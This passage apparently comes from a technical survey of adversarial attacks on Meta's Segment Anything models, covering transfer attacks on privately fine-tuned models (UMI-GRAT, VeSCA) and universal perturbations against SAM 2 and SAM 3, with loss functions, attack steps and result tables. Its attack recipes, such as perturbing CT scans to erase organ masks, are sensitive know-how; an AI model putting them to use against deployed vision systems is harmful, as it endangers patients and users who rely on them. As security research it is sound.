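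Liu and colleagues later ran a similar trial on Meta's online SAM with a perturbation limit of only 4/255. They tested clicks, boxes and the mode that segments everything in a picture, using photographs from three standard datasets. In their examples, RGA broke areas such as the sky into fragments and made the masks of small objects much too large, while Attack-SAM, PATA++ and UAD mostly failed. Because those attacks mostly failed, an arbitrary perturbation of that size probably would not have fooled the demo. But Liu and colleagues also show only selected pictures and give no success rate, and they did not test T-RA.

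A more informative trial could still be done by hand. Someone could choose 50 images in advance, click five random points on the object in each, and record the masks for the clean and attacked versions. Repeating these 250 clicks on a local ViT-H, with and without compression and resizing, would show whether ordinary image processing explains the difference.

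## Attacking privately fine-tuned models through the public SAM

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes SAM to outline organs on CT scans and keeps both the training scans and the fine-tuned model private. An attacker who can alter a scan before the model receives it may not know what the model is for, but can download the public SAM that the hospital started from.

Song Xia and colleagues designed the UMI-GRAT attack for this situation in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*. Qin and colleagues followed in 2025 with the Vertex-Refining Simplicial Complex Attack (VeSCA). Both attacks compute their perturbations on SAM's public encoder without querying the victim model.

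### What the private model inherits

Fine-tuning often leaves most of SAM's encoder in place. The medical model that Xia and colleagues attacked uses LoRA, which freezes the encoder's weights and adds small trainable corrections to some of them. The other models they attacked, which find shadows and camouflaged objects, use adapters, small trainable modules inserted into the encoder. All of these models had fully retrained decoders. An attack on the public SAM's encoder therefore targets weights that the fine-tuned models largely share, unlike an attack on its decoder.

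The simplest attack again pushes the public encoder's features away from those of the clean image. Whether the victim's features move too depends on how much fine-tuning has changed the encoder's response to small changes in the image.

### Why the public gradient can mislead

An encoder passes an image through a series of layers. To calculate how one colour value affects the output, the attacker multiplies the slopes of all the layers, where a slope measures how strongly a layer's output responds to its input. Write $F_i$ for the slope of layer $i$ in the public encoder, $H_i$ for the amount that fine-tuning adds to it, and $\nabla L$ for the response of the loss to the encoder's output. The victim's gradient then differs from the public one by

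$$g_{\text{victim}}-g_{\text{public}}=\nabla L\cdot\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}(F_i+H_i)-\prod_{i=1}^{m}F_i\Big).$$

In a real encoder each slope is a large matrix, but two layers with one number each can show the problem. Suppose the public slopes are 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.2, so brightening the pixel moves the features further from the original. If fine-tuning lowers the second slope by 0.6, to −0.2, the product becomes −0.1. The attacker still brightens the pixel when they should darken it, and because the attack uses only the gradient's sign, it changes the pixel by the full step in the wrong direction.

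The formula is a simplification because it evaluates both products on the victim's intermediate features, while the public encoder computes its own. It also cannot be used to determine how large the deviation is for a particular model, because that size depends on $H_i$.

### The gradient-robust loss

The attacker doesn't know $H_i$, so UMI-GRAT replaces it with random noise multiplied by $F_i$. Xia and colleagues then drop the terms that combine noise from several layers, which leaves a loss that is easy to compute. If $d_i$ is the difference between the attacked and clean features after layer $i$, the attack maximises

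$$L_{\text{GR}}=\Big\lVert d_m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\varepsilon_i\,d_i\Big\rVert,$$

where the $\varepsilon_i$ are random values drawn from a normal distribution. The plain attack would use only $d_m$, the difference at the last layer.

Averaging over the noise shows what the extra terms do. If the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the bars stand for ordinary length, the average of the squared loss is

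$$\lVert d_m\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\lVert d_i\rVert^2 .$$

Disturbing the earlier layers therefore also helps the attack, probably because the effects of fine-tuning build up from layer to layer. The victim's early features should then resemble the public encoder's more closely than its final features do.

### A shared starting perturbation

UMI-GRAT first learns a single perturbation $\delta$, which it uses as the starting point for attacking every image. Xia and colleagues trained $\delta$ on the public ViT-H encoder with 20,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from SA-1B.

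The training keeps two copies of $\delta$. For each picture, it updates one copy with five attack steps that push the features away from their original values, and the other with the smallest change that moves the features past a set distance. It then replaces $\delta$ with the average of the two copies. This is meant to produce a perturbation that disturbs most pictures and can be adapted to a new one in a few more steps.

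Training makes seven passes through the images. The five-step attacks alone take 700,000 gradient computations, but the attacker needs to run the training only once. UMI-GRAT then attacks each new image as follows.

1. Take one step of 4 levels, meant to bring the image's average features closer to those of natural pictures.
2. Add the shared perturbation and cut the sum back to the perturbation limit, 10/255 in the main experiments.
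3. Take ten steps of 2 levels that raise the gradient-robust loss, staying within the limit.

The finished attack took 0.36 seconds per image on ViT-B, compared with 0.32 seconds for MI-FGSM, a standard attack with momentum.

### How much damage UMI-GRAT did

The next table compares UMI-GRAT with MI-FGSM and the strongest of four other attacks. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them while computing gradients. ILPD, which also appeared in the UAD tests, works on features from intermediate layers. Every attack used only the public SAM, with a perturbation limit of 10/255.

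| Victim's task and data | Measure | No attack | MI-FGSM | Best other attack | UMI-GRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs, CT scans | Dice score, lower is worse | 81.88% | 40.83% | 25.7% (BSR) | 5.22% |
| Shadows, ISTD | Balanced error, higher is worse | 1.43% | 4.31% | 5.20% (BSR) | 12.46% |
| Camouflage, COD10K | Structure score, lower is worse | 0.883 | 0.372 | 0.366 (ILPD) | 0.360 |
| Camouflage, CAMO | Structure score | 0.847 | 0.331 | 0.310 (ILPD) | 0.329 |
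| Camouflage, CHAMELEON | Structure score | 0.896 | 0.352 | 0.327 (ILPD) | 0.332 |

On CT scans, the attack removed almost all the overlap between the predicted organs and the correct ones. The other attacks did much less damage at the same limit, so noise alone cannot explain the result.

The shadow model's balanced error rose ninefold to 12.46%, but the model was still right about seven times in eight. Balanced error averages the error rates on shadow and on everything else, so a model that found no shadows at all would score 50%.

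On camouflaged objects, UMI-GRAT had almost no advantage, and ILPD slightly beat it on two datasets by this measure. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the images, which resemble SAM's training images more than CT scans do. In their measurements, MI-FGSM moved the camouflage model's features almost as far as the public SAM's, so there was little deviation to correct. The medical and shadow models' features moved much less than the public SAM's.

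On CT scans, the gradient-robust loss contributed much more than the shared start. Adding only the loss to MI-FGSM lowered the Dice score from 40.83% to 6.34%, while adding only the shared start lowered it to 37.54%. The shared start may have helped little because it came from ViT-H, whereas the medical model uses ViT-B. On shadow segmentation, where the victim model uses a ViT-H encoder, the loss alone raised the error to 8.07% and both components together raised it to 12.46%.

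Combining UMI-GRAT with PGN, an attack that looks for perturbations whose effect changes little when they shift slightly, raised the shadow error to 33.98%. But over five runs on a subset of the data, the same combination averaged 16.41%, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points. The higher figure may depend heavily on which images the test includes.

### A less favourable test on forged photographs

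*ForensicsSAM* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests UMI-GRAT on three SAM-based models that mark the altered parts of forged photographs, again computing every attack on the public encoder. The table gives F1, a measure of overlap with the forged area, averaged over ten datasets at a limit of 8/255. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Victim | No attack | MI-FGSM | BSR | UMI-GRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
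| AutoSAM | 0.626 | 0.248 | 0.256 | 0.260 |
| SAFIRE | 0.572 | 0.382 | 0.353 | 0.390 |
| FakeShield | 0.587 | 0.261 | 0.284 | 0.268 |

UMI-GRAT did no better than plain MI-FGSM on any of these models. FakeShield freezes SAM's encoder and retrains only the decoder, so there was no change in the encoder for the gradient-robust loss to compensate for. On AutoSAM, all the attacks scored between 0.244 and 0.260, even at a perturbation limit of 12/255, which suggests they had already done as much damage as this measure can show.

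Neither explanation fits SAFIRE. Its encoder has adapters, and BSR lowered its score further than UMI-GRAT did, so a stronger attack was possible. The photographs may be close enough to SAM's training images for a plain attack to work well, as with camouflaged objects. UMI-GRAT has so far shown a large advantage on CT scans and shadows, but not on fine-tuned models in general.

Peng and colleagues also built a defence in which a small network detects attacked images and switches on extra modules to correct the encoder's features. Under UMI-GRAT at 8/255, their model's F1 fell only from 0.753 to 0.653. Without the extra modules, it fell to 0.246 under MI-FGSM. Blurring the image is simpler and raised AutoSAM's score under BSR from 0.256 to 0.465, but it also blurs clean images.

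The defence was trained on MI-FGSM attacks on the public SAM, and the attacks used to test its masks were also generated with the public SAM. The results therefore don't show how well the defence would resist an attacker who had its weights. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) addresses the corresponding problem for classifiers, where the defender controls the fine-tuning but not the original training.

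### VeSCA: searching for a region of attacks

UMI-GRAT searches for one damaging perturbation per image, while VeSCA searches for a whole region of them. Qin and colleagues reason that the images that fool the public SAM overlap with those that fool the victim model, and that an image from a large damaging region is more likely to lie in the overlap.

They build the region from simplices. A simplex with two corners is a line, one with three is a triangle, and one with four is a tetrahedron. Here each corner $x_m$ is an attacked version of the same image, and the simplex contains every mixture of its corners:

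$$S=\Big\{\sum_{m}w_m x_m:\; w_m\ge 0,\; \sum_m w_m=1\Big\}.$$

A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices. VeSCA uses four simplices with four corners each.

Suppose the four corners change one colour value by +10, +10, −10 and +10 levels, and their weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The mixture then changes that value by 4 + 3 − 2 + 1 = 6 levels. A mixture never changes a value by more than the largest change among its corners, so if the corners stay within the perturbation limit, every point in the simplex does too.

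The attack builds the region as follows.

1. Compute the first corner with ten momentum steps that push the features away from the original and towards the average features of 40 SA-1B images.
2. Make a starting corner for each of the other simplices by cutting that attacked image into 64 by 64 patches and rotating them at random. At SAM's input size, these patches coincide with the encoder's own.
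3. Add a corner to a simplex, starting from the average of the existing corners.
4. Draw random mixtures from the enlarged simplex and move the new corner to increase their average feature distance from the clean image. Once there are at least three corners, also reward a larger volume.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every simplex has four corners, then draw one random mixture as the attacked image.

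For each simplex, this amounts to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}\big[\,\lVert E(x)-E(x_{\text{clean}})\rVert_1\big]+\lambda\log V(S),$$

where $E$ is the public encoder, $V$ the simplex's volume and $\lambda$ the weight on it. Without the volume term, the corners could all crowd around a single strong attack. For the final draw, VeSCA chooses the weights from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every set of weights equally likely.

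The attacks were indeed fairly even in effectiveness across the region. Those drawn at random were at most about 11% less effective than the one at the centre, and on most measures the gap was below 10%.

### How far VeSCA improves on earlier attacks

Qin and colleagues tested models with three kinds of encoder. The shadow and camouflage models use adapters. SAM-Road, which finds roads in satellite images, has a fully fine-tuned encoder. Grounded SAM uses the public encoder unchanged. The perturbation limit was again 10/255. MIM is another name for MI-FGSM.

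| Victim and data | Measure | No attack | MIM | UMI-GRAT | VeSCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows, ISTD | Balanced error, higher is worse | 1.01% | 3.01% | 11.96% | 13.23% |
| Camouflage, CAMO | Structure score, lower is worse | 0.847 | 0.372 | 0.335 | 0.316 |
| Camouflage, CHAMELEON | Structure score | 0.896 | 0.342 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| SAM-Road, CityScale | Recall, lower is worse | 67.9% | 34.1% | 23.0% | 20.0% |
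| Grounded SAM, SegInW | Average precision, lower is worse | 51.3% | 42.1% | 32.8% | 28.9% |

The SAM-Road result is the most relevant to whether thorough fine-tuning protects a model. SAM-Road's developers had retrained the whole encoder, but a plain momentum attack on the public SAM still halved SAM-Road's recall, the share of roads it finds. The test also supports UMI-GRAT's earlier result on shadows. The error was 11.96% here and 12.46% in the original paper, although the clean error differed.

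VeSCA was the strongest attack on every dataset, but not by much. The 12.7% improvement given in the abstract is the largest relative gain in the table and comes from SAM-Road. Recall there fell to 20.0%, compared with 23.0% under UMI-GRAT, so VeSCA's drop from the clean score was about 6% larger. On the camouflage datasets, the relative gains over the next best attack were between 1% and 5%. Qin and colleagues did not test medical images, where UMI-GRAT had its most dramatic result.

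VeSCA also does far more computation per image. According to the pseudo-code, it needs about 720 gradients for the added corners when using the six random mixtures per step that worked best, compared with 11 for UMI-GRAT after its offline training. The other attacks did not get a similar budget, so some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than the shape of the region. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the shadow error rose as they added simplices, but only up to four or five.

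VeSCA's perturbations may also exceed the size limit. The stated objective keeps every simplex within the limit, but the pseudo-code has no step that enforces this. Rotating patches of a photograph can easily change pixels by more than 10 levels, and each new corner can then move up to 10 levels from its starting point. The actual program may well cut the changes back to the limit. If it does not, VeSCA had an unfair advantage. The paper does not report the size of the final perturbations, so readers cannot rule this out.

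### What each attacker needs to know

Both attackers have the public encoder and the clean image, and neither needs the victim's weights, training data, outputs or prompts. They differ mainly in the other images they use. UMI-GRAT trains its shared start on 20,000 images, while VeSCA needs only 40 for its average features. When Qin and colleagues built their region from UMI-GRAT's shared start, the shadow error was 10.8%, compared with 11.5% when they used the 40 images without rotating patches.

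Qin and colleagues chose VeSCA's number of simplices, weight on volume and other settings by measuring the victim's error on ISTD. An attacker without access to the victim, as the threat model assumes, could not do this. This tuning could favour VeSCA more on shadows than on the other datasets.

Both attackers must also know or guess that the victim was fine-tuned from SAM, and the size of its encoder may matter. Xia and colleagues trained the shared starting point on ViT-H but do not state which encoder they used for the later steps against each victim. An attacker could try all three public sizes, but without queries would not learn which one worked.

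Researchers have since studied similar attackers against other models. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) defines the attacker in nearly the same way for models that analyse video. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) pursues a harder goal against classifiers. The attack makes a public encoder produce the features of a chosen image so that an unknown downstream model gives a specific wrong answer.

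### The missing white-box comparison

Neither SAM paper reports the score of a white-box attack on a fine-tuned victim, so their results don't show how much less effective an attack is without the victim's weights. Qin and colleagues include Attack-SAM as a white-box method, but they ran it on the public SAM and transferred the result to the victim. It was the weakest attack in their comparison and raised the shadow error only to 1.43%.

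Xia and colleagues attacked the medical model with its own weights, but only to compare the direction of those perturbations with that of perturbations computed on the public SAM. The gradient-robust loss made the directions more similar. Xia and colleagues do not report how much the white-box attack lowered the Dice score.

The missing white-box result matters little for CT scans, because UMI-GRAT left a Dice score of 5.22%, and an attacker with the weights could lower it by at most that much. On shadows, UMI-GRAT left an error of 12.46%, so a white-box attack could do much better.

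The UMI-GRAT paper reports white-box scores only for the public SAMs, on 500 SA-1B images in segment-everything mode. Perturbations computed on ViT-H reduced that model's mIoU to 2.25%, and those computed on ViT-B reduced it to 15.41%. The paper does not report the unattacked mIoU or identify the reference masks, and transferring an attack between encoder sizes is a different problem from transferring it to a fine-tuned model.

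Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) made a direct comparison for image classifiers in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. They fine-tuned 352 models from 21 kinds of public encoder, using four datasets and four fine-tuning methods. Their simplest attack uses PGD to push the public encoder's features away from those of the original image, much as MI-FGSM does in the SAM experiments. It was more effective than a strong query attack and often nearly as effective as a white-box attack on the fine-tuned model.

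Arakelyan and colleagues also found that attacking the public encoder directly usually worked better than attacking a surrogate fine-tuned with limited knowledge of the victim model. It is unknown whether this holds for SAM. An attacker who guessed that the hospital's model outlines organs could fine-tune SAM on other CT scans and attack that copy, but neither SAM paper tried this.

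## One perturbation for many images: from SAM to SAM 2 and SAM 3

UMI-GRAT learns one shared perturbation but then adjusts it to each image. With a universal perturbation, the attacker skips that adjustment and adds the same pattern, trained once on a surrogate model, to every new image. Adding the pattern requires no queries or gradients, so the attack is fast enough for live video.

A "universal" perturbation is meant to work across many images, but not necessarily across models. Researchers mostly test these perturbations on the surrogate, the model used to train them, so most results are white-box. Fewer tests use other models, and nearly all of those are closely related to the surrogate.

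### How to train a universal perturbation

The simplest recipe comes from Croce and Hein, whose per-image attack pushes the encoder's output away from its original value. Their universal version does this for $n$ training images at once:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert E(x_i+\delta)-E(x_i)\rVert_2^2 .$$

1. Pick 10 of 100 training images at random and add the current perturbation to each.
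2. For each image, compute the gradient that moves the encoder's output further from its clean value.
3. Scale the 10 gradients to the same length, so that no image dominates, and add them up.
4. Move every colour value of the perturbation by a small step in the direction of the sum, and cut it back to the limit.
5. Repeat with a new selection of images.

Croce and Hein ran 100 rounds on ADE20K images and tested the resulting perturbation on new images, using the same clicks as in their per-image attack. The table gives the mIoU between the predicted and correct masks, which was 59.86% without an attack.

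| Attack on ViT-H (white-box) | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perturbation per image | 16.71% | 11.63% | 9.42% | 7.33% |
| Universal perturbation | 58.98% | 45.09% | 20.08% | 11.24% |

At a perturbation limit of 1/255, the universal perturbation had almost no effect. It needed a limit above 4/255 to match what the per-image attack achieved at 1/255, probably because it can only exploit weaknesses that many images share. At 8/255, the two attacks were almost equally effective.

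Croce and Hein also applied a universal perturbation trained on SAM to SEEM, which has a very different encoder. In their example pictures, SEEM's output stayed mostly stable, especially with its larger encoder.

### DarkSAM

*DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) trains a universal perturbation to make SAM segment nothing, whatever the image or prompt. The main experiments are white-box, since the attacker has the victim model's weights. The paper calls its setting "quasi-black-box" because the attacker doesn't know the user's images.

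The attack has a spatial part and a frequency part. For the spatial part, the attacker gives SAM ten random clicks or boxes on each training image and merges the resulting masks into one foreground. The loss pulls SAM's output values towards −1 in the foreground and +1 in the background. For example, the value might have to fall from 8 to −1 at a pixel on a dog and rise from −10 to 1 in the grass behind it. Meeting both targets would invert the mask, but the masks shown in the paper are almost empty.

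The frequency part uses a wavelet transform, which separates an image's broad shapes from its fine texture. Earlier work had found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape, so the loss rewards changes to the texture and penalises changes to the shapes. The transform is linear, which means that the original image cancels out:

$$\lVert W_{\text{low}}(x+\delta)-W_{\text{low}}(x)\rVert^2-\mu\lVert W_{\text{high}}(x+\delta)-W_{\text{high}}(x)\rVert^2=\lVert W_{\text{low}}(\delta)\rVert^2-\mu\lVert W_{\text{high}}(\delta)\rVert^2 .$$

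Except where pixels reach pure black or white, this part of the loss therefore depends only on the perturbation, not on the image or SAM. It favours fine-grained patterns. Zhou and colleagues found that it helped on datasets other than the training set. Shrinking and JPEG compression tend to remove such patterns, but the only image-processing defences the team tested were changes in brightness and contrast.

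Each perturbation was trained on 100 images, with its size limited to 10/255, and tested on 2,000 images per dataset. The scores below are mIoU with the annotated masks, for ViT-B and perturbations trained on SA-1B. For these scores, each perturbation was tested with the same kind of prompt used in its training.

| Prompt | ADE20K | COCO | Cityscapes | SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click, no attack | 65.39% | 62.79% | 50.70% | 77.21% |
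| Click, DarkSAM | 0.24% | 0.91% | 0.04% | 0.14% |
| Box, no attack | 74.59% | 79.00% | 64.60% | 89.41% |
| Box, DarkSAM | 16.81% | 27.38% | 9.19% | 5.19% |

A perturbation's effect depends on the images and the kind of prompt used to train it. One trained on the street scenes of Cityscapes left a score of 22.23% on COCO with click prompts. Perturbations trained with box prompts lowered the scores for clicks by 55 percentage points on average, while those trained with clicks lowered the scores for boxes by 37.

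Zhou and colleagues report strong transfer from SAM to HQ-SAM and PerSAM, a version that learns a user's own object from one example. All three models used ViT-B encoders, so this is an easy test. For transfer between ViT-B and the larger ViT-L, they show pictures of successful examples. A perturbation trained on SA-1B with ViT-L's own weights lowered ViT-L's score for clicks on that dataset by 48 points, compared with 77 on ViT-B. A perturbation from ViT-B would probably lower ViT-L's score by less than 48 points.

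### What changed in SAM 2 and SAM 3

| | SAM (2023) | SAM 2 (2024) | SAM 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Image | Image or video | Image or video |
| Usual prompt | Click or box | Click or box, often on the first frame only | Short phrase, example box, or a click or box |
| Output | One object | One object, followed through the video | Every object that matches the phrase, or one clicked object |
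| Main addition | – | Memory of earlier frames | Detector for named concepts |

SAM 2 stores features from the prompted frame and some later frames. It combines them with the current frame's features before predicting the mask, so an object can keep its mask even when one frame is unclear.

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson et al., 2025) adds a detector that finds every instance of a concept such as "yellow school bus". A tracker like SAM 2's then follows the objects. The detector and tracker share an image encoder that, as in SAM, does not use the prompt.

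The detector proposes many candidate objects and estimates how well each matches the phrase. A separate output, the presence score, estimates whether the concept appears in the image at all. If $\ell_i$ is the raw score of candidate $i$, $p$ the raw presence score and $\sigma$ the function that turns either into a probability, the final score is

$$s_i=\sigma(\ell_i)\,\sigma(p).$$

Suppose a candidate bus scores 0.9 and the presence probability is 0.95. The final score is their product, 0.86, which is above a threshold of 0.5. If an attack lowers only the presence probability to 0.5, the final score falls to 0.45 and the model no longer detects that bus or any other in the picture.

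### Why attacks on SAM weaken on SAM 2

*Vanish into Thin Air*, from the group behind DarkSAM, compares existing attacks on SAM and SAM 2 with a perturbation budget of 10/255. DarkSAM lowered SAM's scores on two video datasets by 98% of their original value, but SAM 2's by 22%. The researchers attribute the difference to SAM 2's stored prompt and its memory. When they perturbed a single frame in the middle of a video, SAM 2 still segmented it well. Perturbing the earlier frames, whose features were in memory, reduced segmentation quality noticeably more.

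Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because DarkSAM also failed on still frames, where SAM 2 has no earlier frames to use. Even after the researchers retrained DarkSAM on the smallest SAM 2 model, mIoU with click prompts remained at 53% to 64% on still frames and 52% to 68% on video. SAM 2 also has a new image encoder, and the researchers suggest that its design and training data make it more robust.

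Memory can also preserve the damage from an attack. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, November 2026) attacked the largest SAM 2.1 in two ways, either adding one perturbation to every frame of a video or perturbing only the first frame, which carries the prompt. Each video got a new perturbation, so these attacks are not universal across videos. The table gives a score that combines mask overlap and edge accuracy, averaged over four datasets. Without an attack, the score was 87.15.

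| Attack (white-box) | Every frame, 8/255 | First frame only, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DarkSAM | 72.75 | 57.57 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 58.67 | 33.36 |
| DistractAttack | 50.97 | 19.56 |

Attacking only the first frame did more damage, even with half the perturbation limit. The attacker can tailor the perturbation to a single image, and SAM 2 carries the resulting error through the rest of the video. *Vanish into Thin Air* had found first-frame attacks largely ineffective, but it tested them with DarkSAM, which often failed to disrupt the first frame itself.

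Gebremedhin and colleagues' own method, DistractAttack, pushes the tracker towards other objects in the scene that resemble the target. On a scale of tracking quality from 0 to 1, SAM 2.1 scored 0.836 without an attack and 0.420 under the white-box version with every frame perturbed. They also applied perturbations computed for one tracker to another, among SAM 2.1 and four of its variants, and the attacked trackers scored 0.447 to 0.642. All five trackers use the largest SAM 2.1 model and differ mainly in how they handle motion and memory.

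### UAP-SAM2

*Vanish into Thin Air* (October 2025) introduced UAP-SAM2, a universal perturbation for SAM 2. The attacker divides each training frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one prompt. One loss pushes SAM 2 towards classifying the pixels of the segmented objects as background.

Two further losses act on the image encoder's features. Let $\tilde x_i$ be an attacked frame and $e_i$ the average features of several randomly altered copies of the clean frame. The first of these losses lowers

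$$\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(E(\tilde x_i),e_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(\cos(E(\tilde x_i),E(x_k))/\tau\big)},$$

where the $x_k$ are frames from other videos and $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar ones. This makes the attacked frame look less like itself to the encoder and more like unrelated scenes. The other loss lowers $\cos(E(\tilde x_{i+1}),E(\tilde x_i))$, the similarity between neighbouring attacked frames, so that SAM 2's memory no longer matches what it is looking at. The paper prints a minus sign before both expressions, which would make them work against the mask loss if the attacker minimised the sum. The actual program presumably handles the signs correctly.

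Using the weights of the smallest SAM 2 and a perturbation limit of 10/255, UAP-SAM2 reduced the model's mIoU to 37.03% on YouTube videos, 42.47% on DAVIS and 33.67% on MOSE. On all three datasets, it was the strongest of the eight universal attacks compared. SAM 2 averages above 76% on clean data across the tests, so the attack lowered accuracy considerably but did not make the objects vanish. The smallest SAM 2.1 had a higher mIoU under attack, averaging 49.00%.

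The researchers credit the attack's success to its design for video, but on the smallest SAM 2 it did only slightly better on video (an average of 37.72%) than on still frames (42.04%). On the smallest SAM 2.1, it did better on still frames.

They also report strong transfer between two sizes of SAM 2 and the smallest SAM 2.1, and from the smallest SAM 2 to SAM2Long, a variant for long videos. SAM2Long changes how the model uses its memory without retraining it, so the encoder is the same one the perturbation was optimised on. In a harder test, Gebremedhin and colleagues optimised perturbations on the first 100 frames of ten videos and applied them unchanged to much longer stretches of the same videos. Tracking quality recovered by 46.1% under their version of UAP-SAM2 and by 28.7% under DistractAttack.

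### From SAM 3 to SAM 3.1

Universal Concept Disruption (UCD), from August 2026, attacks SAM 3 when the prompt is a phrase. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* describes how to train it in only 200 updates on 100 images, each paired with up to four phrases for objects that appear in it. The loss lowers the highest final scores, shrinks the masks of the best candidates and reduces their overlap with the clean masks. It also pushes the encoder's features away from their clean values.

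The researchers then added the same perturbation to images given to SAM 3.1. The table gives average precision for masks, which is higher when a model finds all the right objects with accurate masks and few false alarms. The last row, which covers only the first two datasets, gives cgF1, Meta's measure for SAM 3, which also counts whether the model correctly reports when a concept is absent. The perturbation limit is 8/255, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

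| Dataset | SAM 3, clean | SAM 3, white-box | SAM 3.1, clean | SAM 3.1, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACo-Gold | 65.68 | 18.69 | 59.87 | 14.43 |
| LVIS | 64.00 | 30.51 | 51.05 | 22.17 |
| RefCOCO | 57.30 | 13.77 | 32.94 | 11.24 |
| PhraseCut | 34.34 | 9.44 | 26.07 | 7.37 |
| OpenImages | 75.85 | 21.23 | 58.81 | 13.10 |
| Average | 59.43 | 18.73 | 45.75 | 13.66 |
| Average cgF1 | 50.32 | 20.49 | 51.72 | 20.24 |

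The attack removed 68% of SAM 3's average precision and 70% of SAM 3.1's, so it transferred without losing strength. The two models are very closely related, which makes this less remarkable for a black-box attack. Meta's *SAM 3* code repository lists SAM 3.1 as an update of 27 March 2026 with new weights. According to Meta, the main change is that SAM 3.1 processes all the objects it tracks in a video together, while SAM 3 needed a separate pass for each. Meta's *SAM 3.1* model page describes the new version as SAM 3 with this addition. The change should not affect how the model finds a named object in a still image, which is what UCD attacks.

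The UCD researchers did not compare the two encoders' weights or features, so it is unclear how similar they are. If they are nearly identical, the test is close to white-box. The clean scores are also odd, because SAM 3.1 scores 14 points lower than SAM 3 on average precision but slightly higher on cgF1, while Meta reports no loss of accuracy. The two tests may have differed in some setting, so the percentage each model lost is a safer comparison than the final scores.

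On SAM 3, average precision was 56.82 under UAP-SAM2. Under a universal version of DarkSAM with the same perturbation limit and training budget, it was 59.52, no lower than the clean score, so noise alone does not explain the results.

The paper's own tests suggest that SAM 3's encoder is a greater weakness than its presence score, which the paper presents as a new weakness. UCD left SAM 3 at 57.34 when it targeted only the presence score, and at 37.45 when it targeted only the candidates' own scores. Removing the part of the loss that moves the encoder's features weakened the attack more than removing any other part. A universal version of UMI-GRAT's gradient-robust attack left SAM 3 at 21.76, only three points higher than UCD did.

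Retraining the detector's later layers on both clean and attacked images, with the encoder fixed, also gave little protection. The original perturbation still reduced average precision from 60.62 to 20.84.

UCD's effect depends heavily on the perturbation limit. The score under attack was 56.73 at 4/255, close to the clean score, and 5.81 at 16/255. Sokoloff and colleagues' per-image attack made SAM 3 miss most traffic signs at only 2/255. The measures differ, but the gap is consistent with Croce and Hein's finding on SAM that a single perturbation for every image has to be considerably stronger than one made for each image.

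### Carrying the damage into clean video frames

The UCD researchers also tested whether a perturbation trained on images affects SAM 3's video mode. They added it to the first frames of 15-frame clips and measured average precision only on the clean frames that followed. The test used 50 videos and 200 video-phrase pairs.

| Attacked frames | Clean frames measured | No attack | UCD |
|---|---|---|---|
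| 1 | 14 | 47.45 | 43.45 |
| 7 | 8 | 48.26 | 42.95 |
| 14 | 1 | 53.94 | 43.58 |

The effect on later frames was modest. SAM 3's design may explain why. The model runs its detector on every frame to find new objects, and regularly corrects its tracker with confident detections (Carion et al.). An object that SAM 3 misses in an attacked frame can therefore return in a clean one.

Applying the perturbation to video mode tests transfer to a new task, not to a model with unknown weights. Carion and colleagues froze the encoder before training the tracker, so video mode uses the same encoder that the attacker had when training the perturbation.

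### A second attack on SAM 3

*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (September 2026), from the same group as DarkSAM and UAP-SAM2, presents AdvPCS. This attack trains one perturbation against clicks, boxes and phrases together, always using the prompts that are hardest to defeat.

1. Write several versions of the phrase with a language model, place clicks at the left, centre and right of the object, and draw boxes of different sizes around it.
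2. For each kind of prompt, keep the version that gives the object the highest detection score.
3. Push both the presence score and the candidates' scores towards a probability of 1%, giving the box prompt five times the weight in the loss for the candidates.
4. Penalise differences between the three kinds of prompt, so that the perturbation does not specialise in one.
5. On video, also make SAM 3's memory change from frame to frame in a different direction than it would on clean video.

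The group trained the perturbations on Meta's SA-Co data with a limit of 10/255. On SA-Co videos with phrases as prompts, mIoU fell from 68.48% to 0.00% for SAM 3, from 68.73% to 1.32% for SAM 3.1, and from 73.52% to 12.50% for EfficientSAM3, a smaller model trained to imitate the SAM family. These scores appear to be white-box, with a separate perturbation for each model. The paper also reports that a perturbation made for one of the three models degrades the other two models' performance.

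Box prompts again gave the most protection. On YouTube videos, SAM 3 kept 6.29% with one click and 39.62% with a box. Extra clicks helped a little, raising the average across three video datasets from 7.45% with one click to 19.71% with five.

The two studies agree that a single perturbation of 8 to 10 levels can make SAM 3 miss most of the objects a user names, and that it also works on SAM 3.1. Both attacks lower the presence score and the candidates' scores together. Both studies also found that DarkSAM hardly works on SAM 3, even after retraining. In the AdvPCS tests on video, DarkSAM lowered the average mIoU only from 78% to about 74%.

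The UCD and AdvPCS comparisons disagree sharply about UAP-SAM2. It barely affected SAM 3 in the UCD comparison, but in the AdvPCS comparison it reduced the mIoU for phrase prompts on SA-Co videos to 1.18%. The most likely reason is training time. The AdvPCS comparison trained each attack for 15 passes over 1,500 frames, whereas the UCD comparison allowed only 200 updates in all. The UCD ranking may therefore show which attack learns fastest from little training rather than which is strongest. The AdvPCS comparison also used a slightly higher perturbation limit, which could matter a great deal because UCD improved quickly between 4/255 and 8/255.

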